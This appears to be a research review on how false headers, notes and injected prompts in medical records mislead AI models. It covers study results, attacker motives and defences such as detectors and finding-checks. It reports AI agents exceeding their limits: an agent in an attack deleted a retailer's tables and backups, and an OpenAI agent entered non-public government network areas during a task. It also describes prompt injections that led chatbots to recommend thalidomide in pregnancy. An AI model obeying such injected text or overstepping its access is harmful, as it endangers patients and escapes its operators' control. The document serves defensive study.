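Lung cancer screening compares CT scans from different dates to see whether a nodule has grown. If one scan loses slices in transfer, the comparison leaves out part of the chest without anyone noticing. The header may still list the scan as complete, for instance because software filled in that field before the slices were lost.

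Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, used this fault to test how vision-language models respond when header and image disagree. The study took 60 pairs of chest CT series from a US screening trial, each pair from the same examination. Avelar made damaged copies by removing slices from one end, cutting a gap or shifting the coverage, which brought the total to 240 cases including the intact pairs. The models saw one front-on view of each series and had to accept or reject the pair. The recorded position of every slice determined the correct answer, so errors were unambiguous.

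The false header was a one-line summary that described a defective pair as complete. When Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, received this line with the image, it reported as defective only 2% of the defective pairs it had caught from the image alone. When it answered first and then received the line, it reported 91% of them.

The table gives this share for Haiku, Anthropic's larger Sonnet 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. In the aligned view, both series share one scale and missing parts appear black. In the native view, the model has to work out the defect from position labels and anatomy.

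| Model and view | Header with image | Header after answer | After answer, with a warning | After answer, as a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, aligned | 2% | 91% | 1% | 52% |
| Haiku, native | 35% | 99% | 9% | 96% |
| Sonnet, aligned | 0% | 21% | 0% | 71% |
| Sonnet, native | 1% | 74% | 0% | 97% |
| Nemotron, aligned | 43% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Nemotron, native | 97% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

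Google's Gemma 4 rose from 11% to 64% in the aligned view, but that result comes from only 15 patients. Avelar left the other five models out of this comparison because they could not distinguish damaged pairs from intact ones. Two of them accepted at least 96% of the damaged pairs, and two others rejected nearly all the intact ones.

The models usually followed whichever source came later. When the Claude models saw the false header first and the image second, the image corrected 98% to 100% of the errors the header had caused. A true header shown after a wrong refusal corrected 87 of 88 such mistakes. A header that falsely reported missing slices reversed all 255 correct decisions to accept intact pairs. A model that never deferred to later information would therefore lose the corrections that true information provides.

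Two controls suggest that pressure alone did not cause the reversals. A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals. A claim that the pair was complete, without the header's figures, reversed at most 5% of the Claude models' detections but 30% to 44% of Nemotron's.

Avelar concludes that models given both sources at once refuse if either one indicates a problem. That describes the Claude models better than Nemotron, which accepted 43% or 97% of the defects it had detected even when it saw the image and header together. Haiku's 2% is also partly due to a general readiness to refuse, since it rejected 55% of the intact pairs in the aligned view before it received any header.

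A one-sentence warning that the header might be wrong, and that the image should prevail if they disagreed, made a large difference. With it, no model in the table admitted more than 9% of the defects it detected. But the warning also led Nemotron to refuse 12% of intact pairs with accurate headers, up from none. Haiku still rejected 95% to 96% of intact pairs when a header falsely reported missing slices.

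The pattern also appeared in 24 unedited pairs whose coverage actually differed. In the aligned view, Haiku dropped 5 of its 23 detections when the false header came with the image and 21 when it came afterwards. The number of dropped detections rose from 0 to 10 of 21 for Sonnet and from 19 to 23 of 23 for Nemotron.

This is the most direct public evidence on headers, but it covers a narrow case. The headers were synthetic summaries, and Avelar tried raw header fields on only one model. The test included no GPT or Gemini model, and none of the headers contained a hostile instruction. The task was quality control, not diagnosis. Avelar does not recommend language models for this task because a simple program that compared pixels missed the defect in only one of 360 images of artificially damaged pairs.

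The result is more worrying for agents than for systems that assemble all the input first. The X-ray system that Huang and colleagues studied gives its model the image and clinical text together. An agent that inspects a scan and then searches the archive would receive the text after the image, which is the riskier order, and as a tool result. Avelar recommends testing such checks with false metadata in both orders. If a model fails, Avelar recommends withholding the metadata or warning the model that the metadata may be wrong.

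### Commands and false statements

Avelar's false header gave the wrong coverage for a scan, and the models drew the wrong conclusion from it, even though it contained no command addressed to them.

Commands of this kind don't belong in a medical record, because doctors don't write progress notes to instruct language models. Software can look for them, but it has to distinguish them from the many legitimate instructions in a record, such as a request to repeat a CT in three months.

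Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a statement is false, because "history of melanoma" is the same phrase whether or not the patient ever had a melanoma. A header that is out of date by accident can also be identical to a forged one, so the header alone may not show whether the error was deliberate.

Developers cannot solve the problem of false notes by telling a model to ignore statements about a patient's history, because an accurate history improves its answers. The defences that Sakib and colleagues tested could stop injected orders but often missed false clinical opinions.

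Many experiments mix commands with false information, which makes their results harder to interpret. A defence that removes every command might cut the attack success rate to almost nothing in one study and make no difference in another.

### Injected medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) describes a simulation of 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for help. In some, hidden instructions adapted to the patient's situation promoted an unsuitable remedy. In others, the hidden instructions included invented meta-analyses or guidelines in support of a dangerous drug.

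Each conversation had six turns. The researchers altered the third turn, in which the patient asks for treatment, and checked whether the model's next answer recommended the unsafe treatment. They ran every scenario three times on three small commercial models, with and without the injection, for a total of 216 conversations.

The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models made unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 controls. It succeeded every time against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku refused all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The other two models recommended it in all six attempts against them.

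The bad advice was still present two turns later in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. The attack may not have caused all of these cases, because 10 of 36 control conversations about opioids also contained mildly inappropriate advice at that point.

In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, this time with simulated malicious code in the user's browser altering the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five runs of one scenario show that a flagship model can fail, but they don't give a reliable failure rate.

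The study is stronger evidence about patient chatbots than about hospital records. The injected text was in the user's own message, so it could be read as the user's request. A hospital model might respond differently to a sentence in an old note. The conversations also had no clinician who could have stopped the advice from reaching a patient.

### When the false text is in a document

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of 9,697 test cases, compares harmful text in the user's question with harmful text in a document that the system has retrieved, such as a fake guideline update. Only 1,226 of the cases are attacks. The rest are ordinary or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse too often.

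An AI judge scored the possible harm of each answer from 0 to 4. Across 13 open models with no defence, text injected into the question led to answers rated severely harmful (3 or higher) in 64% to 99% of cases. Text injected into a retrieved document did so in 2% to 64%. The range for documents rises to 53% to 92% if moderate harm also counts, so the apparent risk from planted documents depends heavily on the threshold.

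These percentages are less reliable than they look. Over a quarter of the judge's replies were unusable, and the researchers counted those as harmful, which is cautious for a safety test but can raise the reported rates. The 8,515 judgments amount to only 131 attacks per model in each of the five set-ups. The models also came from older families, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with false statements that contained no commands. They added one plausible but false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions, mostly in the style of exams. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models got 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly wrong after the sentence was added, usually giving the answer it supported.

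The attack success rate depended heavily on the apparent source of the false sentence. It was 69.5% when the sentence seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, 65.2% when it was a neutral statement, and 18.5% when it appeared as the patient's own belief. This is a problem for hospital records because clinicians often restate what patients tell them in professional language. A mistaken belief might therefore become more persuasive to a model each time someone copies it.

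Medical knowledge gave limited protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy on the original questions, at 83.5%, but the false sentence overturned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 had 81.3% accuracy, and the false sentence overturned 36.1% of its correct answers. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little but made both Gemini models easier to mislead.

The models did much better when they also saw a true sentence supporting the right answer, even alongside false sentences supporting every wrong answer. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, although 18.7% of the originally correct answers still became wrong. A real record usually contains some evidence for the correct diagnosis, so the danger for a patient with a full history may be smaller than in the single-sentence test. That test better represents a patient whose earlier records consist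 of one letter.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed samples of the questions and the answers. In 84.3% of the sampled questions, the panel judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added. Some of the models' "errors" on the rest may therefore have been reasonable responses to a changed case.

The panel also found that 34 of 89 reviewed answers (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the falsehood, and could cause serious harm. This percentage probably overstates the risk across the whole benchmark, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with about 62% overall.

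### False reports beside a real image

In radiology, a model has both the image and the text, so it could in principle check one against the other. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues tested this in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) with 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal. They replaced the text accompanying each X-ray with a report from another patient who had the opposite result.

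When the text was false, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. All eight models scored between 17% and 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers kept the correct text and swapped the X-ray instead, GPT-5 still gave the original patient's answer 82% of the time.

The models' reliance on the text was partly justified, since GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. But a model that follows the text cannot independently check a report, so its agreement with the report provides little reassurance.

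Unrelated old reports reduced the strongest models' accuracy much less. Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five, including a brain MRI and a knee X-ray, all with contrary findings. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. A large model may therefore be largely unaffected by misleading reports about other body parts but still be misled by one about the body part in question.

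The effect also depends on the kind of document. In *MC-CXR*, which shares its first and last authors with *MPIB*, Lee and colleagues found that a false reason for the examination did the least damage of the misleading texts tested. A false preliminary note on the current X-ray did the most, overturning an average of 78.1% of correct answers. This matters for hospitals that chain AI tools together, because a second model may receive the first one's draft as a preliminary note.

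However, the ten models in that test were poor at reading the X-rays. From the image alone, they picked the correct finding out of 12 only 8.3% to 35.8% of the time, and random guessing would give 8.3%. Some of the correct answers they later changed were therefore probably lucky guesses. Accurate text and images also changed an average of 28.8% of the correct answers, so the models' answers were unstable even without false information.

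Instructions to favour the image have had uneven results. In experiments by Restrepo and colleagues, such an instruction made no meaningful difference. In a small *MC-CXR* trial, naming the image as the main evidence did not clearly help GPT-5.5 either. Telling the same model to prefer the image when it conflicted with the note reduced errors caused by false preliminary notes from 77% to 41%. This instruction is closer to Avelar's successful warning, which also said what to do about a conflict. But the defects in Avelar's study were easy to see, and such an instruction can help only if the model reads the image correctly.

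### False evidence after the model has answered

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with false medical claims in 1.2 million trials, without images. The models gave in more often when the user challenged an earlier answer (7.0%) than when the claim was part of the first question (2.5%). This agrees with Avelar's finding that later information is more dangerous.

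Citing several invented sources in the first question raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them in a later challenge lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning contained more scrutiny of the sources in the second case. A header may escape that scrutiny because it looks like data from the hospital's system rather than an argument from a user. No experiment has yet directly compared headers with invented sources.

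In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes-or-no questions about real CT, MRI and X-ray images. If a model answered correctly, a simulated user contradicted it up to ten times. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a fake prescription with the wrong diagnosis.

The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, but this figure includes conversations with no forged document. The effect of the document varied by model. It raised the share of abandoned answers from 45.9% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one script, but lowered the share from 77.7% to 50.9% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with another, apparently by prompting the model to re-examine the image.

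In 915 conversations, a model recognised the forgery, dismissed the document and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those it later gave the wrong answer. Even when a model sensibly objects to a document, a radiologist therefore still has to check that its conclusion matches the objection. The fake was crude, with placeholder names, so the models might dismiss a realistic one less often.

### What a deployed product passes to its model

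All of these results depend on the false text reaching the model. Record text already reaches a model in live care. The model that Huang and colleagues studied receives the stated reason for the examination, so a false referral could reach it without unusual software.

Models that summarise reports depend even more on the text, because they have no image to consult. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed terms in real CT and MRI reports and asked six models to rewrite them for patients. They counted a summary as a failure if it left out the change, because a summary should match its source. A model that summarises correctly will therefore pass a false report on to the patient.

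The research agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026) can read still more. They use FHIR to search patients' problem lists, test results and clinical notes, and can then create orders. The designers modelled this test environment on hospital systems, and any product with similar tools would read notes by many different people.

The case for headers as a route for injection is much weaker. The viewers from Novara and London both withhold the header from the model. *Meta-CLIP* (Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) describes header data as underused even in training medical models, and its own model learns from header data but doesn't need it after training. Other products may pass header text or a summary of it to the model, as Avelar's test assumes, but there is little public evidence of how many do. Kelly's warning about DICOM headers remains plausible, but the scale of the risk is unknown.

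### No public test from archive to decision

No public study appears to have followed false content from a hospital's archive or record system, through a deployed AI product, to a clinician's decision. Existing experiments start with the text already in the model's input and usually end with the model's answer. Lee, Jang and Choi say that *MPIB* measures harm only after a system has retrieved the planted document.

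Tests of agents come closer to a working record system but are also incomplete. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a server with 785,207 records from 100 patients. When an agent submits an order, the server acknowledges it without saving it. This is a sensible way to study proposed orders, but it can't show whether a pharmacy system would have blocked a bad order or a nurse would have questioned it.

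The danger to a patient depends on a chain of events:

chance of harm = chance that false content enters × chance that it reaches the model × chance that it changes the answer × chance that a clinician acts on the answer and the patient suffers

Each chance after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened. Nearly all the percentages from these studies measure the third step. Suppose, for illustration, that a product passes one in five false statements in the record to its model, that 90% of those change the model's answer, and that clinicians act on half of the wrong answers with harmful results. Then 9% of the false statements in the record would harm someone. If the product passed every false statement to the same model, the figure would be 45%.

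The first two steps could raise or lower the risk. An archive or a vendor's software may rewrite or drop a false entry before the model sees it. It may also copy the entry into several places or deliver it after the model has answered. In Avelar's test, delivering it after the answer raised the failure rate from 2% to 91%. A vendor may have added a warning like Avelar's, or may never have tested for the problem. Hospitals can't learn any of this from the name of the model a product uses.

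The last step, review by a radiologist, is just as uncertain. A radiologist with the scan on screen might immediately catch a false statement about a visible tumour, but would have much more trouble catching a false patient history, since the scan may contain nothing that contradicts it.

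## Who might attack and what they would gain

False headers and notes can mislead a model, but an attacker needs a reason to plant them. Most people who attack hospitals want money, and they already make it by stealing data or locking systems. Those who might profit from a false diagnosis are mostly different people, and many of them cannot get into a hospital's network.

The table sets out the main candidates. The gains are possibilities, while the last column covers events on the public record.

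| Who | Access needed | Possible gain from false content | Documented so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion gang | A break-in that allows changes to stored data | Payment for revealing which files are false | Ransomware and data theft on a large scale |
| State-linked group | A break-in at a hospital or a connected institution | Harm to a chosen patient, or distrust of a hospital's data | Some espionage, and control of a university imaging server |
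| Insider | A staff login that can add or edit data | Hiding an error, or harming or favouring a patient | Snooping, and theft of data for fraud |
| Person who wants a false diagnosis | The ability to submit a letter, form or scan | An insurance payment, a benefit or treatment fees | Fraud using stolen identities, which needs no false diagnosis |
| Careless sender | The ordinary right to send data | None | Data lost, exposed or sent to the wrong recipient |

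### What attackers do to hospitals now

The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US healthcare in 2025, for a total of 642 incidents. Financial services came second with 447, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). For 2024, the AHA gave 238 ransomware incidents and 206 breaches. Ransomware therefore nearly doubled in a year while breaches fell by about 12%, although some of the change may be due to what victims chose to report.

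John Riggi, the association's cybersecurity adviser, attributes the vast majority of the ransomware attacks to foreign gangs, mainly Russian-speaking ones, that hope for a large payment. *Healthcare in Europe* cites at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024, more than in any other essential sector.

In its yearly study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon counted 1,438 in healthcare between November 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review. Outsiders were behind 81% of them. The motive was financial in 99% and espionage in 2%, a total above 100% presumably because an attacker can have both motives.

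These figures are good evidence about theft and extortion, but they would barely show tampering. *Verizon*, a HIPAA Journal article on the same study, reports 1,492 incidents, of which 1,438 were breaches, meaning confirmed disclosures of data. An intruder who changed a scan without exposing anyone's data could appear only among the other 54. The FBI totals have the same limitation because they count only ransomware attacks and data breaches.

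Even for theft, the full extent can take a long time to emerge. Ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, in February 2024. The company issued its final notification twenty months later, reporting that 192.7 million people were affected, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

### Extortion gangs

Ransomware replaces files with encrypted versions, so a gang that locks an image archive must already be able to change its contents. Many of the intruders behind the 460 attacks counted by the FBI could probably have falsified records, but as far as anyone knows, they locked them instead. This is stronger evidence about criminals' preferences than evidence from an empty decoy server, because the intruders were inside organisations with real patients.

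In Vienna, Renato Cuocolo described a scheme in which a gang corrupts a few of a hospital's files and sells it the list of good ones. Gangs might switch to this from locking systems if hospitals get better at restoring them from backups. But the gang would have to convince the hospital that it had altered files and that its list was accurate, and a hospital with intact backups could find the changes itself by comparing the two versions. An AI model also adds little to this scheme, because doctors need scans they can trust whether or not a model reads them too.

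### The MONAI Label intrusion

State-linked groups account for little of the statistics, but one suspected case directly involves medical-imaging AI. Amazon's threat intelligence team published its report on the case on November 20, 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the team had found an unprotected server on September 10. The server was running Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to probe a network's defences, and still held the operator's prompts and records of earlier activity.

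The operator gave the agents the addresses of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine, but left the choice of methods to the agents. Most of the attempts failed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success. On another server they tried more than 30,000 password combinations. The third target ran a medical-imaging program with an unreported flaw, and the agents went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

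Amazon didn't name the program. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, infers that it was MONAI Label, because its maintainers published a notice of such a flaw on November 18 and credited Amazon's disclosure account. Reed also corrects a headline that put the whole takeover at 11 minutes. The agents gained full control of the server only in a later session.

MONAI Label is a server that research teams use to mark up scans and train imaging models, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). It requires no login by default. The maintainers fixed the source code in October and released a patched version on November 22.

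Neither Greig nor Reed mentions altered images, labels or model outputs, though an intruder with full control of such a server could probably have changed all of them. False labels would have been a different attack from prompt injection, because they corrupt a model during training instead of misleading a finished one. The operator had asked only for access and had picked universities, not clinics, so the imaging software may simply have been the first weak point the agents found.

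Greig reports that the attacker used the same flaw to breach a second university, while The Hacker News reports that Amazon believes this happened but has not confirmed it. Amazon would not name the universities or their country, and neither account connects the servers to a hospital.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on November 23. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) reports that federal civilian agencies had until November 26 to deal with the flaw and that CISA listed its use in ransomware as unknown. Reed points out that the catalogue entry is inconsistent with CISA's assessment in the flaw's public record, which gave exploitation as "none". The entry also doesn't identify the attacks it is based on, so it doesn't independently confirm Amazon's account.

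Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, clocks set to Chinese time and the choice of targets. Reed thinks language and clock settings are easy to fake and considers the choice of targets better evidence. Nobody has linked the attack to a named group or established that a government was behind it.

The case is therefore strong evidence that attackers with AI agents can take over software that handles medical images, but it gives little reason to think that a state wants to falsify scans. Attackers other than states also use these tools. Reed describes a separate operator, apparently motivated by money, who used Cairn and other agents against online retailers. The operator compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees and stole more than 600,000 payment card records from two of them.

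While cleaning up in one of the retail attacks, an agent deleted 180 database tables at a bicycle retailer, including the retailer's own backup tables. This should worry hospitals more than the theft of card numbers, because an attacker who only wants to steal patient data could accidentally destroy some of it in the same way.

### Insiders

Insiders were once involved in most of the healthcare incidents Verizon counted. *Verizon 2018 Protected Health Information Data Breach Report* (Dissent, 2018) reproduces Verizon's figure of 58% of 1,368 incidents from 27 countries. Many insiders wanted money, which they sought by such means as tax fraud or opening credit lines with stolen details. Others were curious about celebrities or relatives. Verizon also counted 94 breaches in which the motive was fun (Fortune, 2018).

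The insider share of breaches has since fallen to 30% in the 2025 edition of Verizon's main study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches, by the numbers*, and to 19% in the 2026 edition. The 2018 figure counts incidents, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later two. The total number of breaches also fell between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so the recent drop in the insider share is not just due to more attacks by outsiders. If the percentages apply to all breaches, the number involving insiders fell from roughly 460 to 270.

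Those numbers probably include many honest mistakes. Across all industries, deliberate misuse of legitimate access accounted for only 3% of breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, down from 8% in the 2024 edition.

A staff member with the right login could add a false statement to a record and would know which patients and doctors it affected. They might do this to hide a mistake or to hurt someone. An AI model could help them avoid blame, since a false finding that first appears in an AI draft looks like a software error. But the insiders in these figures looked at or took data, and the figures don't show how many changed any.

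### People who want a false diagnosis

People who would gain from a wrong diagnosis have the clearest motive to give a model false information. A patient might want an insurance payment, a disability benefit or a particular drug. A dishonest clinic could charge for treating an illness that its patient doesn't have.

The fraud that Verizon documented in 2018 was different, because a thief who wants to open a credit line in a patient's name needs the patient's details to be correct. Most stolen records are likewise worth less if they are wrong. False medical claims are a familiar problem for insurers, but they deceived people long before hospitals had AI models, so they don't show that anyone has tried to deceive a model with one.

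A model might add the appearance of an independent opinion to a false report. In the chest X-ray experiments by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 usually followed a false report even when the image contradicted it. A claimant who sent in a false outside report might therefore get back a draft that seemed to confirm it. If a radiologist signed the draft, the claimant's assertion would become a hospital finding, which an insurer is more likely to accept. This is an inference from laboratory results, and a radiologist who looked at the scan might well reject the draft.

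### Senders who make mistakes

A careless sender can produce the same input as an attacker without gaining anything from it. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the most common errors in Verizon's latest healthcare figures were sending data to the wrong recipient, losing devices or portable media, and misconfiguring systems, for instance by exposing a data store to the internet.

Verizon counts these as privacy breaches. If the recipient files a misdirected report under one of its own patients, a model would also read another person's diagnosis as part of that patient's history. The breach figures don't show how often this happens.

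Senders, such as patients who hand over image discs, may also not know that they are passing on something harmful. Healthcare in Europe reports that Reza Forghani, one of the radiologists behind the joint ACR and SIIM guidance, warned that attackers can use USB drives and image discs to introduce malware. He said hospitals should never load the contents without a careful check.

AI tools now also send information to the wrong people by mistake. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case, involving no attack, in which an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old recurring invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there.

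### The case for simpler crimes

A sceptic would argue that anyone able to change hospital data has simpler ways to make money or do harm than prompt injection. An extortionist can lock the data and a thief can sell it, and neither needs to influence a model. Someone who wants to injure a patient could falsify a blood result, as Dameff and colleagues showed in 2018, and mislead the doctor directly.

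Going through a model adds steps that can fail. If 9% of false statements ended in harm, as in the earlier made-up example, an attacker would need about 11 attempts, on average, for one success:

1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11

With a single target, the attacker may not get 11 attempts, and each one could leave a trace.

Attackers' behavior so far fits this argument well. Intruders have controlled ransomware-infected networks, the decoy OpenEMR systems and a server full of imaging software, and public accounts describe them stealing data, locking files and trying to keep their access. If falsifying diagnoses paid better, some of them would probably have tried it by now. However, tampering can go unnoticed, which weakens this reasoning.

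AI doesn't obviously change the comparison either, because agents like those in the Cairn attacks make theft and extortion easier as well as break-ins.

### Attackers who have no simpler option

The sceptic's argument works best for people who have already broken in, and much less well for those whose only access is the right to send a document. A patient filling in a questionnaire or a clinic writing referral letters can't lock the archive or sell its contents, so it doesn't matter that those crimes would pay more. Their alternative to deceiving the model is deceiving a doctor, and the same false letter might do both.

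An attacker could also gain more when the model can act. Writing for Axios, Bettelheim lists deleted information, changed passwords and modified doctors' orders among the things that might go wrong when agents have broad access. Experts also told Axios that an outsider might use injected prompts to take over a physician's agent, look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems.

Unlike false diagnoses, that possibility weakens the sceptic's case because it requires no unusual motive. The outsider wants patient data, which attackers are already known to want, and uses prompt injection only as a means of getting it. Someone who could not have stolen records directly might be able to do so with the agent's access.

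Hospitals are starting to use such agents. In a survey that Bettelheim cites, covering 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 28% had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that benefits from concern about uncontrolled access. The published percentages also don't separate agents that can change a clinical record from those that schedule appointments or only search, and how much danger the agents add depends on that difference.

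An agent can also exceed its limits without an attacker, while doing an ordinary task. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government network that held information on the country's universal health programme. This incident doesn't show that outsiders can steer a hospital's agent.

### The search for a confirmed case

None of the public accounts of these attacks contains a confirmed prompt injection against a hospital's AI model. Bettelheim presents a hijacked agent as a possibility but gives no example. The MONAI Label intruders attacked the software around the models, and the descriptions of the OpenEMR and Mirth Connect attacks don't mention models.

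A case could still have gone unreported, or been reported somewhere less prominent. Nobody keeps a register of such incidents comparable to the FBI's ransomware totals, and a hospital that discovered one might treat it as a misdiagnosis or a filing error. To prove an attack, investigators would need a copy of exactly what the model received, evidence that the false text changed the answer, and some sign that whoever wrote the text meant to deceive.

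Amazon could reconstruct the MONAI Label intrusion in such detail because the attacker left the agents' complete history on an open server. Someone investigating a false referral letter would probably have only the letter, and its author could say the false information was a mistake.

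## Whether warnings, detectors and reviewers catch the deception

An investigation into a false referral letter usually starts after the letter has done harm, if it starts at all. To prevent that harm, either the software around the model or the clinician who signs the report must detect the falsehood while the case is still open. Researchers have tested both safeguards, but rarely together.

### Warnings, detectors and training

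The easiest defence to add is a warning in the model's instructions that the data may be misleading. Developers can also use delimiters to mark where the patient's data starts and ends, or repeat the task after the data so that the hospital's own instructions come last.

Warnings have a mixed record. Avelar's sentence about unreliable headers prevented most errors, while hidden text still succeeded 44% of the time against the defensive prompt that Akbasli and colleagues tried. A study of biased questions by Dietrich's team in Toronto, described by RSNA, found a result in between. Misleading hints cut ten models' average accuracy on questions with images from 59.5% to between 15% and 20%. Telling the models to look for and ignore such hints restored 15.8 percentage points. Showing them one example of the mistake restored 24.9, which still left their accuracy well below normal.

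A detector is a separate program that reads the record before the main model does. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection, and DataSentinel is a language model that its developers tuned to detect injections. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose model to find the injected text, then deletes it and passes the rest to the main model.

Developers can also train the main model to resist prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign, for example, is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as untrusted.

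Sakib and colleagues compared warnings, detectors and reviewers in October 2026 on 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They added one passage to each patient's record to support a wrong answer. They used eight types of passage from earlier research, two based on commands to the model and six on persuasion. They counted an attack as successful only if the system had first answered correctly and then switched to the attacker's chosen answer.

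They tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, each alone and in MDAgents, a system that assigns harder cases to a team of AI agents. They also tested Qwen in MedAgents, where AI specialists discuss a case until they agree. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the eight types.

| Defence | Qwen alone | Qwen, MDAgents | Qwen, MedAgents | Llama alone | Llama, MDAgents |
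|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 27% | 22% | 52% | 61% |
| Warning | 20% | 19% | 11% | 51% | 61% |
| Task repeated after the data | 24% | 26% | 20% | 53% | 56% |
| Delimiters | 30% | 28% | 18% | 54% | 62% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18% | 19% | 14% | 28% | 36% |
| DataSentinel | 19% | 18% | 13% | 29% | 37% |
| PromptArmor | 14% | 15% | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta-SecAlign | not tested | not tested | not tested | 49% | 55% |
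| Checking judgements against findings | 4% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 7% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every passage that contained an order but made no difference to the six persuasive types, a split that the averages don't show. It therefore looks much more useful on Llama, which followed almost every order when it had no protection. PromptArmor did best of the existing defences because it also removed some of the persuasive passages. But it flagged nothing in MedMisBench or MPIB, where the false text contains arguments for a conclusion but no orders.

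In this experiment, any record that PromptGuard 2 or DataSentinel flagged received no answer, a further drawback that the table doesn't show. That may be acceptable for a report-drafting product, since the radiologist can write the report unaided.

Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, lowered the attack success rate by only a few percentage points. When it ran inside MDAgents, accuracy without any attack fell from 81% to 62%. This is one model with one style of training, so it doesn't rule out better results from training on false clinical statements.

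### Several agents reading the same record

Medical multi-agent systems imitate case conferences. If one agent makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. On ordinary medical questions, these systems often perform better than a single model.

Using a team of agents did not consistently protect against planted text. Qwen did about as well in the MDAgents team as alone and somewhat better in MedAgents, while Llama did worse in a team than alone.

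Voting corrects errors only if the voters err independently, but every agent in these systems reads the same record. When Llama ran in MDAgents without an attack, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five. When the false passage was added, they did so for almost two thirds of records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. The skin-cancer agent that Paul and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

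In most earlier research on attacks against teams of agents, the attack began with one compromised agent, so the other agents still had clean data and could object. Those results are too optimistic for a hospital, where a false note in a patient's record corrupts the data that all the agents share and leaves none of them with a basis for objecting.

The apparent source of a claim may also affect whether a reviewing model accepts it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports a pilot study in which an imaging agent stated a position, was given false findings, and then had to defend or revise that position. The agent gave way more readily to some supposed sources than to others. The researchers had expected no difference, because Gaube and colleagues had found that wrong advice lowered people's accuracy whether it seemed to come from an AI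 or a human.

### Checking each judgement against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues propose the defence in the last row of the table. They illustrate it with an exam case about a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After the researchers added a false note that presented reassurance as the expert consensus, MDAgents recommended reassurance and follow-up instead.

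The defence takes over once the system has given that answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a recommendation. Among the sentences shown in the example, one is an observation and two are interpretations. The first interpretation is that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk, and the second is the false note.

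2. A larger model looks for any interpretation that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. The false note supports reassurance, so the check continues. If no interpretation had any bearing on the answer, the answer would stand.

3. The larger model then judges each interpretation using only the observations and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore who supposedly made the claim. The statement about the viral load passes and the false note fails.

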